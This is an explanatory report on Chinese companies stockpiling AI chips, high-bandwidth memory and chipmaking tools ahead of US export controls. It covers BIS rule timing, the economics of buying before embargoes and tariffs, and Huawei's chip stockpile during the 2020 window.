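# Stockpiling of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory ahead of export restrictions

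## AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and how an export rule takes effect

Stockpiling ahead of an export restriction means buying more of a product, or buying it sooner, because the buyer expects a government to stop its sale. Chinese technology companies have done this repeatedly since 2020, as the United States has restricted one technology after another. They have bought AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory that goes into those chips, and the machines that make both. A company with two years' supply can carry on for roughly two years after a rule takes effect, so the size of these stocks affects how soon the controls cause shortages.

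### What there is to store

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Both tasks require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs thousands of them at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to meet earlier US limits. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, makes a rival line called Ascend.

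AI chips spend much of their time idle, waiting for data from memory, because processors have improved much faster than the connections that feed them. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem. A manufacturer joins several memory dies (a die is a single piece of processed silicon before packaging) into a stack, using tiny vertical connections that run through the silicon. Stacks sit right beside the processor on a shared base, which has room for far more parallel channels than ordinary memory, located elsewhere on the circuit board, can use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight stacks.

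*Export Controls and HBM*, a December 2024 analysis by Wang, estimates that HBM makes up half or more of the total cost of an AI chip. According to AI Frontiers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce 97% of HBM. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is several years behind them.

Chips, memory stacks, dies and machines can all be stored, but they age differently. The simplest case is a finished AI chip, which will work as well after two years in storage as it did when new, though competitors will have something better by then. Wang noted that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were still training their models on Nvidia chips they had bought before restrictions began.

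An HBM stack has to be packaged next to a processor die before it can be used, so stockpiled stacks are useful only if there are enough processor dies to match, and vice versa. Stacks also become outdated as new generations are released, and AI Frontiers points out that a company stuck with old HBM makes an inferior chip however fast its processor is.

Stockpiling chipmaking machines differs from stockpiling chips because the machines can be used to make more chips for years. But a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, also needs spare parts, servicing and software, often from the company that built it, and a government can cut those off later.

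### From rumour to deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its main tool is the licence requirement, a rule that an item may go abroad only with the government's permission. Whether an item needs a licence can depend on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to a BIS brochure for new exporters.

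The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought HBM under control in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers any stack whose memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is more than 2. A stack of 100 square millimetres that moves 400 gigabytes per second, for example, has a ratio of 4. BIS used this ratio instead of plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit, so buyers could not switch to a weaker grade.

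Most of that memory comes from South Korea. BIS controls it through foreign direct product rules, which extend US authority to certain foreign-made goods produced using American technology, software or tools. The rule set a presumption of approval for shipments to companies from outside China and the other countries under US arms embargo. It set a presumption of denial for everyone else, which is close to a ban for Chinese buyers.

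Controls of this kind usually pass through several stages before they take effect. The formal dates below come from the rule and from a Bureau of Industry and Security notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). The figure of nine months of warning is an estimate by AI Frontiers.

| Stage | What happens | The HBM rule | What a buyer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press leak | Reporters learn that officials are considering a control | About nine months of signals | Place new orders and wait for delivery |
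| Allied talks | Washington presses other governments for matching limits | Japan lobbied over the terms | Keep ordering, and watch which products come up |
| Announcement | BIS releases the text | 2 December 2024 | Buy whatever sellers have ready |
| Publication | The text appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal | 5 December | The same |
| Effective date | The rule becomes law | 2 December | The same, if compliance comes later |
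| Compliance date | Exporters must obey | 31 December | Take delivery of goods the savings clause covers |
| Savings clause | Shipments already under way may finish | Aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025, complete by 3 February | Nothing further without a licence |

The stages do not always occur in the usual order. This rule became law three days before its official publication, and exporters of HBM then had four more weeks before they had to comply.

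The announcement lag is the time between the first credible public sign of a control and its formal announcement. The grace period is the time from the announcement to the compliance date. For HBM, the lag was about nine months and the grace period was 29 days, so a buyer who followed the news had most of its time to stockpile before the announcement.

US law did not require BIS to grant the 29-day grace period. The statute behind the controls exempts them from the usual requirements to propose a rule, take comments and delay its effect, and BIS invited comments only after issuing the rule. BIS said it staggered the dates to give companies time to classify their products and prepare. Other parts of the rule, including a new list of warning signs for exporters and a clause on software keys (the codes that unlock a program or a machine), applied from 2 December with no grace period.

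That clause matters for anyone storing equipment. If a company is added to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, and its software now needs a licence, each new key needs one too, even for a program the company already uses. The rules for machines are less strict. The Bureau of Industry and Security specified that moving a tool from a warehouse abroad to the factory that was its intended user at the time of export does not count as a new transfer. The tool therefore has to be exported before the deadline but can be installed afterwards.

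A US deadline also does not necessarily cut off every supplier. The December 2024 rule left exemptions for firms in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls, so access to some of their machines depended on the Japanese and Dutch governments. The allied lag is the delay before an ally adopts a matching control. During that time, a buyer can purchase from one country what another has stopped selling.

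The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bring a rule into force within days. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, is dated 15 November 2026. The rule was in force on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The law firm also observed that people in the industry had generally anticipated some of the provisions, so companies may have had informal warning of these well before the four days of formal notice.

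### Letters that skip the stages

BIS can act more quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a binding order that requires the company to get a licence for particular items, customers or destinations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) compares the other kinds of letter BIS sends exporters. In some, BIS names a suspicious foreign party, and in others it asks the recipient to look harder at certain transactions. Companies may treat these other letters as suggestions, at some risk to themselves if a violation later comes to light.

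A notice telling an exporter that it needs a licence can take effect without publication or a grace period. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), a part of the export regulations, lets officials give such notice orally in many cases, if they follow up in writing within two working days. Under nine of its provisions, including the one on military end uses, an exporter whose goods are already in transit when the notice arrives must halt the transaction until it has a licence, whereas a savings clause would let the shipment proceed.

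A licence requirement can also apply to an item that was not controlled the day before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022, before it issued its broad rule that October. Nvidia was one of them. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes Nvidia's filing to the US securities regulator, which describes a licence requirement on its A100 and H100 chips "effective immediately". In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed a similar notice covering the H20.

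The seller learns of a letter from BIS before the buyer does, and by the time the buyer finds out, it may be too late to act. A letter therefore removes the grace period but not the announcement lag. A nervous customer can still act on months of rumours, and knowing that BIS might send a letter at any moment is itself a reason to buy early. Many observers and companies had expected a restriction on the H20 before it came, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules on*.

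### Telling stockpiling from ordinary demand

Not everything a company buys before a deadline is stockpiling. The quantity of interest is excess purchases:

excess purchases = actual purchases − purchases the same buyers would have made had they expected no control

The first term can be counted, at least in principle. The second has to be estimated because it describes something that never happened, and in a market growing this fast the choice of estimate can decide the answer. Suppose a company bought 100 chips in one spring and 200 the next, just before a deadline. If its needs had stayed flat, the excess is 100. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue grew 73% in the year to April 2025, according to Nvidia (2025). If the buyer's needs had grown at that rate, it would have wanted 173 chips anyway, and the excess is 27. At 106%, the annual growth in total revenue that Nvidia reported for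 a quarter in mid-2026, there is no excess. Worldwide revenue is a crude proxy for what Chinese companies wanted, and it mixes prices with quantities, but the example shows that growth could explain most of a doubling in purchases that looks like panic buying.

Heise online gives two reasons for the rise in H20 orders in early 2025: Chinese companies wanted chips to run the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and they feared that the new Trump administration would restrict the H20. Either would have raised orders in the same months. Knowing whether the chips went straight into working data centres or into storage would help separate the two, but not fully, since a company afraid of a cut-off might install chips before it needed them.

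Order figures can also mislead, because some orders are never delivered. In the quarter when the H20 notice arrived, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chip before the licence requirement and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Adding the two together would overstate what reached customers by more than half.

Customs statistics mostly do not show how many AI chips or how much HBM a country has imported. International tariff codes group AI processors with other processors and controllers, and HBM with other memory. A chip mounted in a server is recorded as part of a computer. Chipmaking machines have their own heading, so trade data is a better guide to imports of those machines than of chips.

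### What each kind of evidence can show

Company filings are the best available evidence of how much was delivered, because a listed company faces legal consequences for false statements to investors and its sales figures record goods that changed hands. But those figures are usually in dollars rather than chips, and filings seldom name the customer or explain why it bought. Forecasts in filings are less reliable than completed accounts. In April 2025, Nvidia expected charges of $5.5 billion over the H20, as Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported, but six weeks later it booked $4.5 billion.

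Customs data comes next. Its categories are broad, but it records goods crossing a border, and a sharp one-month jump in shipments from one country can corroborate a claim from another source.

A teardown, in which engineers open a product and identify the silicon inside, is the strongest evidence of which chips the product contains. It can establish that a Chinese AI chip uses Samsung memory of a certain generation, even if the seller says the parts are domestic, but not how many more of those memory stacks are in storage.

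AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, though it calls this estimate highly uncertain. It calculates that this would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips if each chip takes eight stacks and 70% of the packaged chips work. That result is correct only if "dies" means stacks, since 7 million divided by eight, times 0.7, is 612,500. If they were single dies, with eight to a stack, the total would be under 80,000 chips. The same article also converts China's imported stacks into finished chips, apparently without deducting any for failures. Applying the same 70% would cut that figure by 30%.

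Anonymous sources are the least reliable evidence for quantities, because outsiders cannot check their claims and the sources may want tighter or looser controls. However, they are often the only evidence of motive. A supplier's employee may know that a customer asked for a year's worth of memory at once, and why, long before any of it appears in accounts. More of the numbers also come from anonymous sources than it first appears. For example, AI Frontiers gives a count of the stacks that Chinese companies "reportedly" bought in the last month before the HBM deadline, then uses that count to calculate how many chips Huawei can build.

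## Stockpiling before embargoes and tariffs in history and economic research

A company that hears a rumour of a coming export control has to decide whether to buy now or wait. Importers of oil, gas and consumer goods have faced the same decision for decades, and economists have studied it in theory and in trade data.

### When buying early pays

Buying early makes sense if

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that supply stops before the buyer would otherwise have bought. L is what the buyer would lose by going without the item, minus the price it would have paid, and c is the cost of holding the item until the buyer needs it, which covers interest, storage and any fall in its value as better products come out.

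Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will need a $12,000 chip in six months. Buying it today costs $360 in interest and $240 in storage and insurance, and the chip loses $1,800 of its value in the meantime, so the holding cost, c, is $2,400. If lacking the chip would cost the company $10,000, buying early pays once the risk of a cutoff, p, exceeds 24%. Obsolescence accounts for three-quarters of the holding cost. For a product that kept its value, c would be $600 and the company should buy early at any risk above 6%. If a domestic chip could replace the original and reduce the loss to $4,000, the threshold would rise from 24% to 60%.

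The company can also use the chip immediately. If it earns $1,500 from the chip during the six months, the net cost of buying early falls to $900 and the threshold to 9%. So a company with room in its data centres has much more reason to buy early than one that would leave the chips in a warehouse.

In practice, the company can reconsider every month. Waiting another month saves about $400 in holding costs, so it should wait as long as the chance of a cut-off that month is below 4%. A buyer that is sure of a few weeks' warning can wait to buy until the warning comes, but one that expects no warning has to buy once the monthly risk passes 4%, perhaps long before any rule exists.

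### Reserves under the threat of an embargo

Economists arrived at much the same condition by studying fuel. Chaton, Creti and Villeneuve (2008), in *Storage and Security of Supply in the Medium Run*, modelled a natural gas market that faces a constant risk of a permanent disruption. Traders store gas if they expect the rise in price to cover their costs. With r as the annual interest rate, λ as the annual risk of disruption and storage itself almost free, some storage pays if

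crisis price ÷ normal price > (r + λ) ÷ λ

This is the early-purchase condition in another form. The loss from having no gas is the difference between the crisis price and the normal price, and the holding cost is a year's interest on the normal price. At an interest rate of 5% and a risk of one disruption in twenty years, traders store gas only if a crisis would at least double the price.

If the product also lost 30% of its value each year through obsolescence, the price in a crisis would have to be eight times the normal price to justify storage at the same risk. With the same loss of value but a 50% annual risk of disruption, 1.7 times would be enough. People rarely stockpile goods that lose value quickly to guard against unlikely disruptions, but they may well do so when they expect one within months.

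The amount of warning affects when traders buy. In the basic model, the disruption can come at any moment, and traders buy quickly at first and then more slowly as their stocks approach a limit. Chaton and colleagues added an "alert" that comes a known time before the disruption. If the alert comes early enough, traders wait until the disruption is close, then buy faster and faster as it approaches. If it comes later, the price jumps on the day of the alert. If it comes very late, traders hold some stock permanently, even before the alert, because they would have less time for a final rush.

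Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977) studied how stockpiling affects the seller in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, written after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, when the United States was planning a national reserve. They treated an embargo as an effectively infinite price. In their simplest model, a cartel sets a price in each of two periods, and the importing country's government can buy extra in the first period to release in the second. The reserve reduces what the country needs to buy in the second period, which forces the cartel to lower its price then.

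The table gives their result for an interest rate of 5%, a price of 100 without a stockpile, and a country that would consume 100 units per period if the product were free.

| | No stockpile | With a stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Price, first period | 100 | 103 |
| Price, second period | 100 | 72 |
| Purchases, first period | 50 | 76 |
| Purchases, second period | 50 | 36 |
| Consumption, first period | 50 | 48 |
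| Consumption, second period | 50 | 64 |

Purchases rise by half and then fall well below normal. Consumption barely changes in the first period, so first-period sales alone would greatly overstate demand. The importing country's surplus, meaning the value its consumers get beyond what they and the government pay, rises by 7.7%. The cartel's revenue also rises, by 6.0%. Nichols and Zeckhauser proved that a seller in this position can never lose from its customer's stockpiling, because it could keep charging its old price and collect some of the money sooner.

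In the chip trade, the seller and the government threatening to stop sales are separate parties with different aims. Nvidia gains from early orders much as the cartel does, but the US government wants Chinese companies to end up with fewer advanced chips, so a rush of orders works against its policy.

*Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) leaves out the cartel and analyses a small country under threat of embargo. As Chaton and colleagues describe the model, the country builds its stock at a world price that its purchases do not affect. This assumption fits a single small buyer of chips better than a handful of Chinese technology companies that all order from one supplier. *Optimal stockpiling policies for resource-dependent economies* (Behrens, 1990) extends the analysis to countries that produce some of the resource and use it as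 an input to other goods. The best policy then depends heavily on whether the country can borrow freely and how it can redeploy its workers and capital during an embargo.

Several buyers together may store too little or too much. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, two independent countries hold less than 60% of the stock that a single country of the same total size would, because each relies partly on the other to push prices down. But a company that fears a cut-off stores chips mainly for its own use, and its rivals' orders may leave fewer for it to buy. Klumpp and Su (2024) studied excessive stockpiling in *Stockpiling and Shortages*, using toilet paper during the COVID-19 pandemic as their example. When supply is short and prices cannot rise to match it to demand, buyers who expect a shortage stockpile, which worsens the shortage and encourages more stockpiling. The same market can settle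 at a mild or severe level of hoarding, so the size of a rush may be a poor measure of the underlying shortage.

A buyer threatened with an embargo can also learn to make the product at home. Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, considered a country whose production costs fall with experience, which gives it a reason to start producing before any embargo. A large stock gives the buyer time to develop a replacement, but Bahel (2011), in *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, considered stockpiling and research together and found that the incentive to develop a replacement is weaker when the reserve is large and grows as it runs down.

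### China's tariff votes in the 1990s

The best measurements of early buying come from a tariff increase on Chinese goods that the United States threatened during the 1990s but never carried out. These goods entered the country at the low tariffs it gave most trading partners, but the president had to renew this status every summer, and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal. The threat became serious after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and in the early 1990s the House passed bills to end the status. Ending it would have raised tariffs about tenfold on average.

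Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, used this calendar to measure stockpiling. Importers faced a risk every spring that had usually passed by the end of summer, and it was much greater for some products than for others. The economists used monthly trade data for 1,812 product categories to test whether imports rose more before the vote in categories that faced a larger threatened tariff increase.

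They also had to rule out ordinary seasonal demand. American shops buy toys before Christmas, so the economists compared US imports from China with US imports from elsewhere. Chinese factories close for the New Year, so they also looked at China's exports to Europe. They then compared the 1990s with the years after the annual votes ended, up to 2007. Together, these comparisons estimate what importers would have bought without the threat, which is needed to calculate excess purchases.

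For a product facing the median threatened tariff increase, about 31 percentage points, imports rose to 8% above their earlier level around June and fell to 8% below it the following winter. The swing was about twice as large for products that are easy to store as for other products. This supports stockpiling as the explanation, because a general rise in demand for Chinese goods would not obviously be larger for storable products.

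Importers stockpiled in response to a small risk. Alessandria and colleagues fitted an inventory model to the data and estimated that importers put the chance of revocation at about 3.2% a year on average. With a 31-point tariff increase, the expected cost was only about 1% of the goods' value. In the model, a typical product loses nearly 5% of its value for each month in storage, including interest, so ordering early to avoid the risk is worthwhile only up to about six days ahead. But if every importer moves six days' worth of orders into the three months before a vote, imports in those months rise by about 7%. This rough estimate is close to the measured increase, though partly because the economists chose the model's storage costs to fit the same data.

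The probability is less certain than the swing in imports. Handley and Limão, two other economists who studied the episode, estimated the probability at about 13% from longer-term changes in trade. Alessandria and colleagues argue that comparisons over many years pick up other changes in the Chinese economy. Their own estimate depends on how well an inventory model describes importers, and it varies from 1.5% to 4.5% when they change the model's assumptions. Using a buyer's purchases to infer how much it feared a cut-off requires a good estimate of its holding costs.

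The same method would be hard to apply to AI chips. The tariff votes took place every year and affected thousands of products, whereas each chip control took effect once and affected only a few buyers, in a market where demand was already growing fast. Also, no other country buys the same chips in the same way without fearing a control.

### Tariff cuts and threatened sanctions

Buyers delay purchases when they expect trade to become cheaper. Khan and Khederlarian (2018), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, studied the North American Free Trade Agreement, under which the United States cut tariffs on Mexican goods in stages announced years ahead. Importers put off purchases and drew down their inventories before each cut, then bought heavily once the lower tariff applied. According to Alessandria and colleagues' summary of the study, each 1% of expected tariff reduction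 lowered imports by roughly 4% to 6% in the short run. The cuts were certain and their dates were public, which helps explain importers' strong reaction.

Khan and Khederlarian were mainly concerned with a measurement error that also applies to export controls. Comparing imports just before a tariff cut with imports just after it overstates the tariff's effect, because the difference includes purchases that buyers only postponed. Stockpiling causes a similar error when a ban is coming. It makes sales just before the ban unusually high, so the drop afterwards exaggerates how much the buyer has lost.

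American importers also stockpiled ahead of the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Imports reached a record in March and fell sharply in April. Gold and medicines, which are valuable for their size and cheap to store, made up much of the surge.

Evidence on sanctions is closer to the case of chips but less precise. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) compared the effects of threatened and imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. Afesorgbor used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, the distance between them and other features, and attributed the remaining difference to the sanction. Imposed sanctions reduced trade, but threatened sanctions increased it. Stockpiling is a natural explanation for the increase. However, governments may be more likely to threaten a country when trade with it is already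 growing, and a gravity model can only partly correct for this. It is also impossible to tell from total trade between countries whether buyers stored the extra goods or used them.

### Oil keeps its value, chips fall behind

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States in the 1930s and built up a reserve in case the US government stopped the sales. In July 1941 the US government froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil trade. The reserve kept the Japanese navy running, but it shrank every month, which strengthened the argument in Tokyo for seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while Japan still had the fuel to do it.

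Western oil importers built reserves after the 1973–74 embargo. A 1975 US law set a target of one billion barrels, with half to be in place by the end of 1982 (Nichols and Zeckhauser). In *Strategic Stocks Weaken Threat of Oil Export Cuts* (2006), Tippee, who edited the *Oil & Gas Journal*, reported that by 2006 the 26 members of the International Energy Agency held 4.1 billion barrels of crude oil and products in public and compulsory industry stocks. Governments directly controlled 1.4 billion of them. Tippee argued that cutting off exports no longer gave producers the leverage it had in 1973.

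As with oil, a few suppliers control most of the trade in chips, and buyers cannot quickly replace them. A stockpile of either therefore reduces the leverage of anyone who threatens to cut off supply.

Oil costs far less to hold, relative to its price, than chips do. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an estimate from the 1970s that storing oil in underground salt caverns cost about $1 a barrel to set up and less than a cent a barrel each year after that. Even small costs affected their results. When they assumed costs of 10 cents a barrel per year for storage and 20 cents a barrel for production, the largest stock an importer would want fell by about a third. Ten cents was a little over 1% of the price a monopolist would have charged in that example. The $12,000 chip in the earlier example loses a larger share of its value than that in a month through obsolescence alone, so a company would need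 to see a much more immediate danger before stockpiling chips.

Chips, however, have one large advantage over oil because they can run for years, while oil is gone once it is burned. A company that buys a year's supply of chips early and installs them has more computing power throughout that year and still has the chips at the end. A refinery has to stop when it runs out of oil, but a company cut off from new chips can keep running the ones it has installed, though it can't expand or replace them.

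A chip buyer also cannot always get as many chips as it is willing to pay for, whereas the theory of oil reserves generally assumes that a buyer can find more oil at some price. Chip factories take years to build, and other customers may have reserved the output of existing ones, so a company with good reason to buy early may still receive little before the deadline.

### Sudden sanctions and the value of a threat

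The argument for imposing sanctions without warning is that a target cannot prepare for a risk it does not foresee. Afesorgbor's results give this limited support, since he estimates that a threat increases shipments to the target before reducing them. But a government cannot keep surprising the same buyers. After one sudden ban, companies will consider another more likely, including on products that nobody has yet proposed to restrict. Huawei's stockpiling in 2020 followed earlier American action against the company.

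However, the threat of sanctions may achieve the aim by itself. Sanctions reduce trade for both countries, so a target that is willing to concede has good reason to do so before they begin. If many targets do, most of the sanctions that governments impose will be in disputes that a threat failed to settle, and a study of imposed sanctions alone will underestimate the effectiveness of threatening and imposing them. A government that acts without warning avoids a round of stockpiling but gives up the chance of an early concession.

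Stockpiling weakens such a threat, because the target loses less from a cut-off as its reserves grow. If the product can be stored, a long negotiation may give the target time to build up enough that it no longer has much to fear. But stockpiling is expensive. In Alessandria and colleagues' model, the possibility of a 30% tariff lasting one year lowers importers' annual profits by about 3% to 7%, even if the tariff never comes, and it hurts small firms most. A threat alone can therefore make trade with the target more costly.

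Whether a government should warn of restrictions in advance depends largely on its aim. If it wants the target to change its behaviour, for example by releasing prisoners, it has to tell the target what to do and give it time to comply. If it wants to keep a product out of the target's hands, which is the main purpose of US controls on AI chips, there may be no concession that would satisfy it, and the warning mostly gives buyers time to order. Governments often want some of both, and in that case a warning can be worth giving even though some stockpiling will follow.

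A threat also loses force if the government keeps making it and never follows through. Alessandria and colleagues estimate that importers put the chance of China losing its tariff status at 6% to 7% a year in the mid-1990s, after Bill Clinton had campaigned on tying the status to human rights. Clinton kept renewing it, and the estimated chance fell to almost zero after 1997, then rose again in 2000 when Congress voted on making the status permanent. Imposing embargoes that do not work is no better. In 1988, the economist Alasdair Smith, writing about Western trade with the Soviet bloc, argued that the United States might have ended up in "the worst of all possible worlds" by becoming known for ineffective embargoes. Companies that expect embargoes adjust their investments to avoid them, so a country with that reputation can lose business even in years when it imposes none.

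## Huawei and the 120-day window of 2020

In May 2020, after Huawei had been under US export restrictions for a year, BIS moved to stop foreign factories from making the company's chips. Chips already in production could ship until 14 September, a period most accounts call the 120-day window. Huawei's buying before that date was the earliest of the large chip rushes, and the only one in which outsiders have been able to track the stock until it ran out.

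### A rule that reached foreign factories

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell Huawei American goods and technology. But Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the company's most important chips, including the Kirin processors in its phones, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. "Huawei has been able to find workarounds mainly by using offshore chip fabrication facilities," a senior Commerce Department official said, according to Export Compliance Daily.

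The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), took effect on 15 May 2020. It required a licence to supply Huawei with any chip made abroad from a Huawei design if the factory's essential equipment was a product of certain US technology or software. Testing machines counted as essential. Almost every advanced chip factory has such equipment, so TSMC could no longer make Kirin chips without permission. TSMC could still use the same machines to make chips designed by other companies, and Huawei could still buy them.

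The savings clause covered chips whose production had started before 15 May if they left the country by 14 September, 122 days later. The rule gives only the date, and the 120-day figure comes from reports such as Technology's Legal Edge (2020). The 120th day was a Saturday, which may explain the difference.

Huawei could therefore use the window to collect chips already in production, but not to order new ones. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so TSMC had time to finish those chips, but any that it started from 16 May needed a licence, however quickly they were ready. Huawei had to place its orders before the announcement. American newspapers had been reporting since February that officials were considering such a rule, which gives an announcement lag of about three months, and the Entity List had given Huawei reason to worry well before that.

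### The August tightening

Several commenters on the May rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Huawei could get around the rule by buying chips designed by others. BIS closed that route on 17 August. Under its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a chip from a factory with the specified American technology needed a licence, "no matter from whose design", if it would go into a Huawei product or if Huawei was a party to the sale. The requirement also applied to unfinished wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, the change covered a wide range of off-the-shelf products.

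The deadline remained 14 September. Companies making standard memory for Huawei could deliver whatever they had started before 17 August, but they had four weeks to do so, while TSMC had been given four months to deliver Kirin chips. Memory makers had, however, been free to sell to Huawei all summer.

One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to extend the original window to 15 November, arguing that six months was a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused, replying that it had worked with many producers to set the length and that no other producer had asked for more time. BIS seems to have matched the window to the factories' production schedules so that they would not have to scrap half-made chips, and Huawei's larger stock was a side effect.

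BIS would normally deny licences, but it would consider applications case by case for chips that could support only 4G or older networks. This exception later determined what kind of phone Huawei could sell.

### What Huawei bought

Neither TSMC nor Huawei has published how many chips TSMC delivered during the window. Taiwanese newspapers reported in May 2020 that Huawei had placed rush orders worth about $700 million. In July, TSMC told investors that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship anything after 14 September. Both accounts can be true if Huawei placed the orders before the rule, but TSMC could deliver only what it had already put into production, so deliveries may have been worth much less than $700 million. The cut-off affected more than phones, because TSMC also made the dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

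The best public figure for memory comes from Micron, which told investors that Huawei accounted for about 10% of its sales in the quarter ending in early September 2020. Huawei was evidently still buying heavily just before the deadline, though the figure doesn't show how much of this exceeded its normal needs.

Huawei is not a listed company, but it publishes a summary of its audited accounts, which gives a better idea of the scale. The figures below, in billions of yuan at the end of each year, come from its *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2020*.

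| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 35.4 | 58.5 | 89.2 |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 17.1 | 27.1 | 24.9 |
| Finished goods | 26.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Dispatched goods and contract work | 11.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Other | 4.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Total inventories | 94.5 | 165.4 | 167.3 |

Huawei seems not to have finished stockpiling before the May rule, although its total inventory barely changed in 2020 after rising by 75% in 2019. Raw materials (first row), the most likely category for purchased parts awaiting use, grew by another 52% in 2020, while finished goods fell by a third.

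If Huawei's raw material inventory had grown only as fast as its revenue since 2018, it would have reached about 44 billion yuan by the end of 2020. It was actually about 45 billion yuan ($7 billion) higher, which gives a rough estimate of the excess. About 16 billion yuan of that excess had built up by the end of 2019, so more than a third of it predates the May rule.

This estimate could be too high because raw materials include screens and casings as well as chips, and the pandemic gave every manufacturer a reason to hold more parts. But the accounts date from 31 December, when Huawei had been using up its stock for 15 weeks, so the peak may have been higher.

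Some of what Huawei bought turned out to be useless. It wrote down inventories by 3.8 billion yuan in 2019 and 11.3 billion in 2020, compared with 5 million yuan in 2018. Huawei said in its accounts that the US rules might prevent it from using certain materials and half-finished goods in production. It also had contracts it could not cancel, for parts it might no longer need, and its provision for losses on them rose from 4.5 billion to 15.4 billion yuan. Together, the write-downs and new provisions cost Huawei about 22.5 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) in 2020, nearly a third of its operating profit.

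Ordinary obsolescence does not explain losses on this scale. Stored phone parts are useless until the company has the full set, just as memory stacks are useless without processor dies, and a second rule, like the one in August 2020, can prevent the company from getting the missing parts.

The buying also used up cash. Huawei's cash flow from operations fell by 61% in 2020, to 35.2 billion yuan. Huawei attributed this to investment, depreciation and a 45% fall in what it owed suppliers. Its advance payments to suppliers tripled to 8.8 billion yuan, which is consistent with an effort to secure parts.

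### How long the phone chips lasted

In March 2021 Ken Hu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had stockpiled enough chips for two years (Cha, *Event on the 31st*). This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's accounts if Hu meant the whole company at its usual size. The goods Huawei sold in 2020 cost it 460 billion yuan, so 89 billion yuan of raw materials would have lasted about ten weeks at that rate. Even if the entire stock consisted of chips, it would have lasted two years only if chips made up less than a tenth of Huawei's costs. Two years is more plausible for network equipment, which Huawei sells in far smaller numbers than phones.

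Huawei ran short of phone chips much sooner. Richard Yu, who ran its consumer business, warned in August 2020 that production of its high-end Kirin processors would stop in mid-September. Huawei reserved the best of its remaining Kirins for expensive models, and in November it agreed to sell Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Its P50 flagship, launched in July 2021, used a Qualcomm processor in some versions and a Kirin in others. Even the Kirin versions had no 5G, although the processor supported it, because Huawei could not get the necessary radio parts.

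The research firm IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and 189 million in 2020. Another firm, Omdia, estimated about 35 million for 2021. The chip shortage was one cause of the decline. Huawei's totals also excluded Honor's phones after the sale, and its new models had lacked Google's apps since the 2019 listing, which hurt sales outside China.

The market research firm Counterpoint tracked the Kirin chips more directly. HiSilicon's share of the world's smartphone processors fell from 16% in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.4% in the second quarter of 2022 and zero in the third, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*. TechNode (2022) gives zero for the second quarter as well, presumably because of rounding. Counterpoint concluded from checks with distributors and consumer sales data that the stock was finished, as SiliconANGLE's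 *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022) reported. This is good evidence that phones with these chips had stopped reaching shops, but Huawei could still have held a reserve for repairs.

The stock lasted about two years after the deadline, but only because Huawei used it slowly. Counterpoint put HiSilicon's share at 3% in the third quarter of 2021. If the share fell steadily between the known figures and the phone market stayed the same size, HiSilicon supplied about as many processors from October 2020 to mid-2022 as it would have in six months at its 2020 peak rate.

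After its Kirin chips ran out, Huawei could no longer make 5G phones. Analysts told Asia Times that the company could still make 4G models for Africa and Latin America with cheaper chips from Qualcomm and the Chinese designer UNISOC.

### What the stock bought

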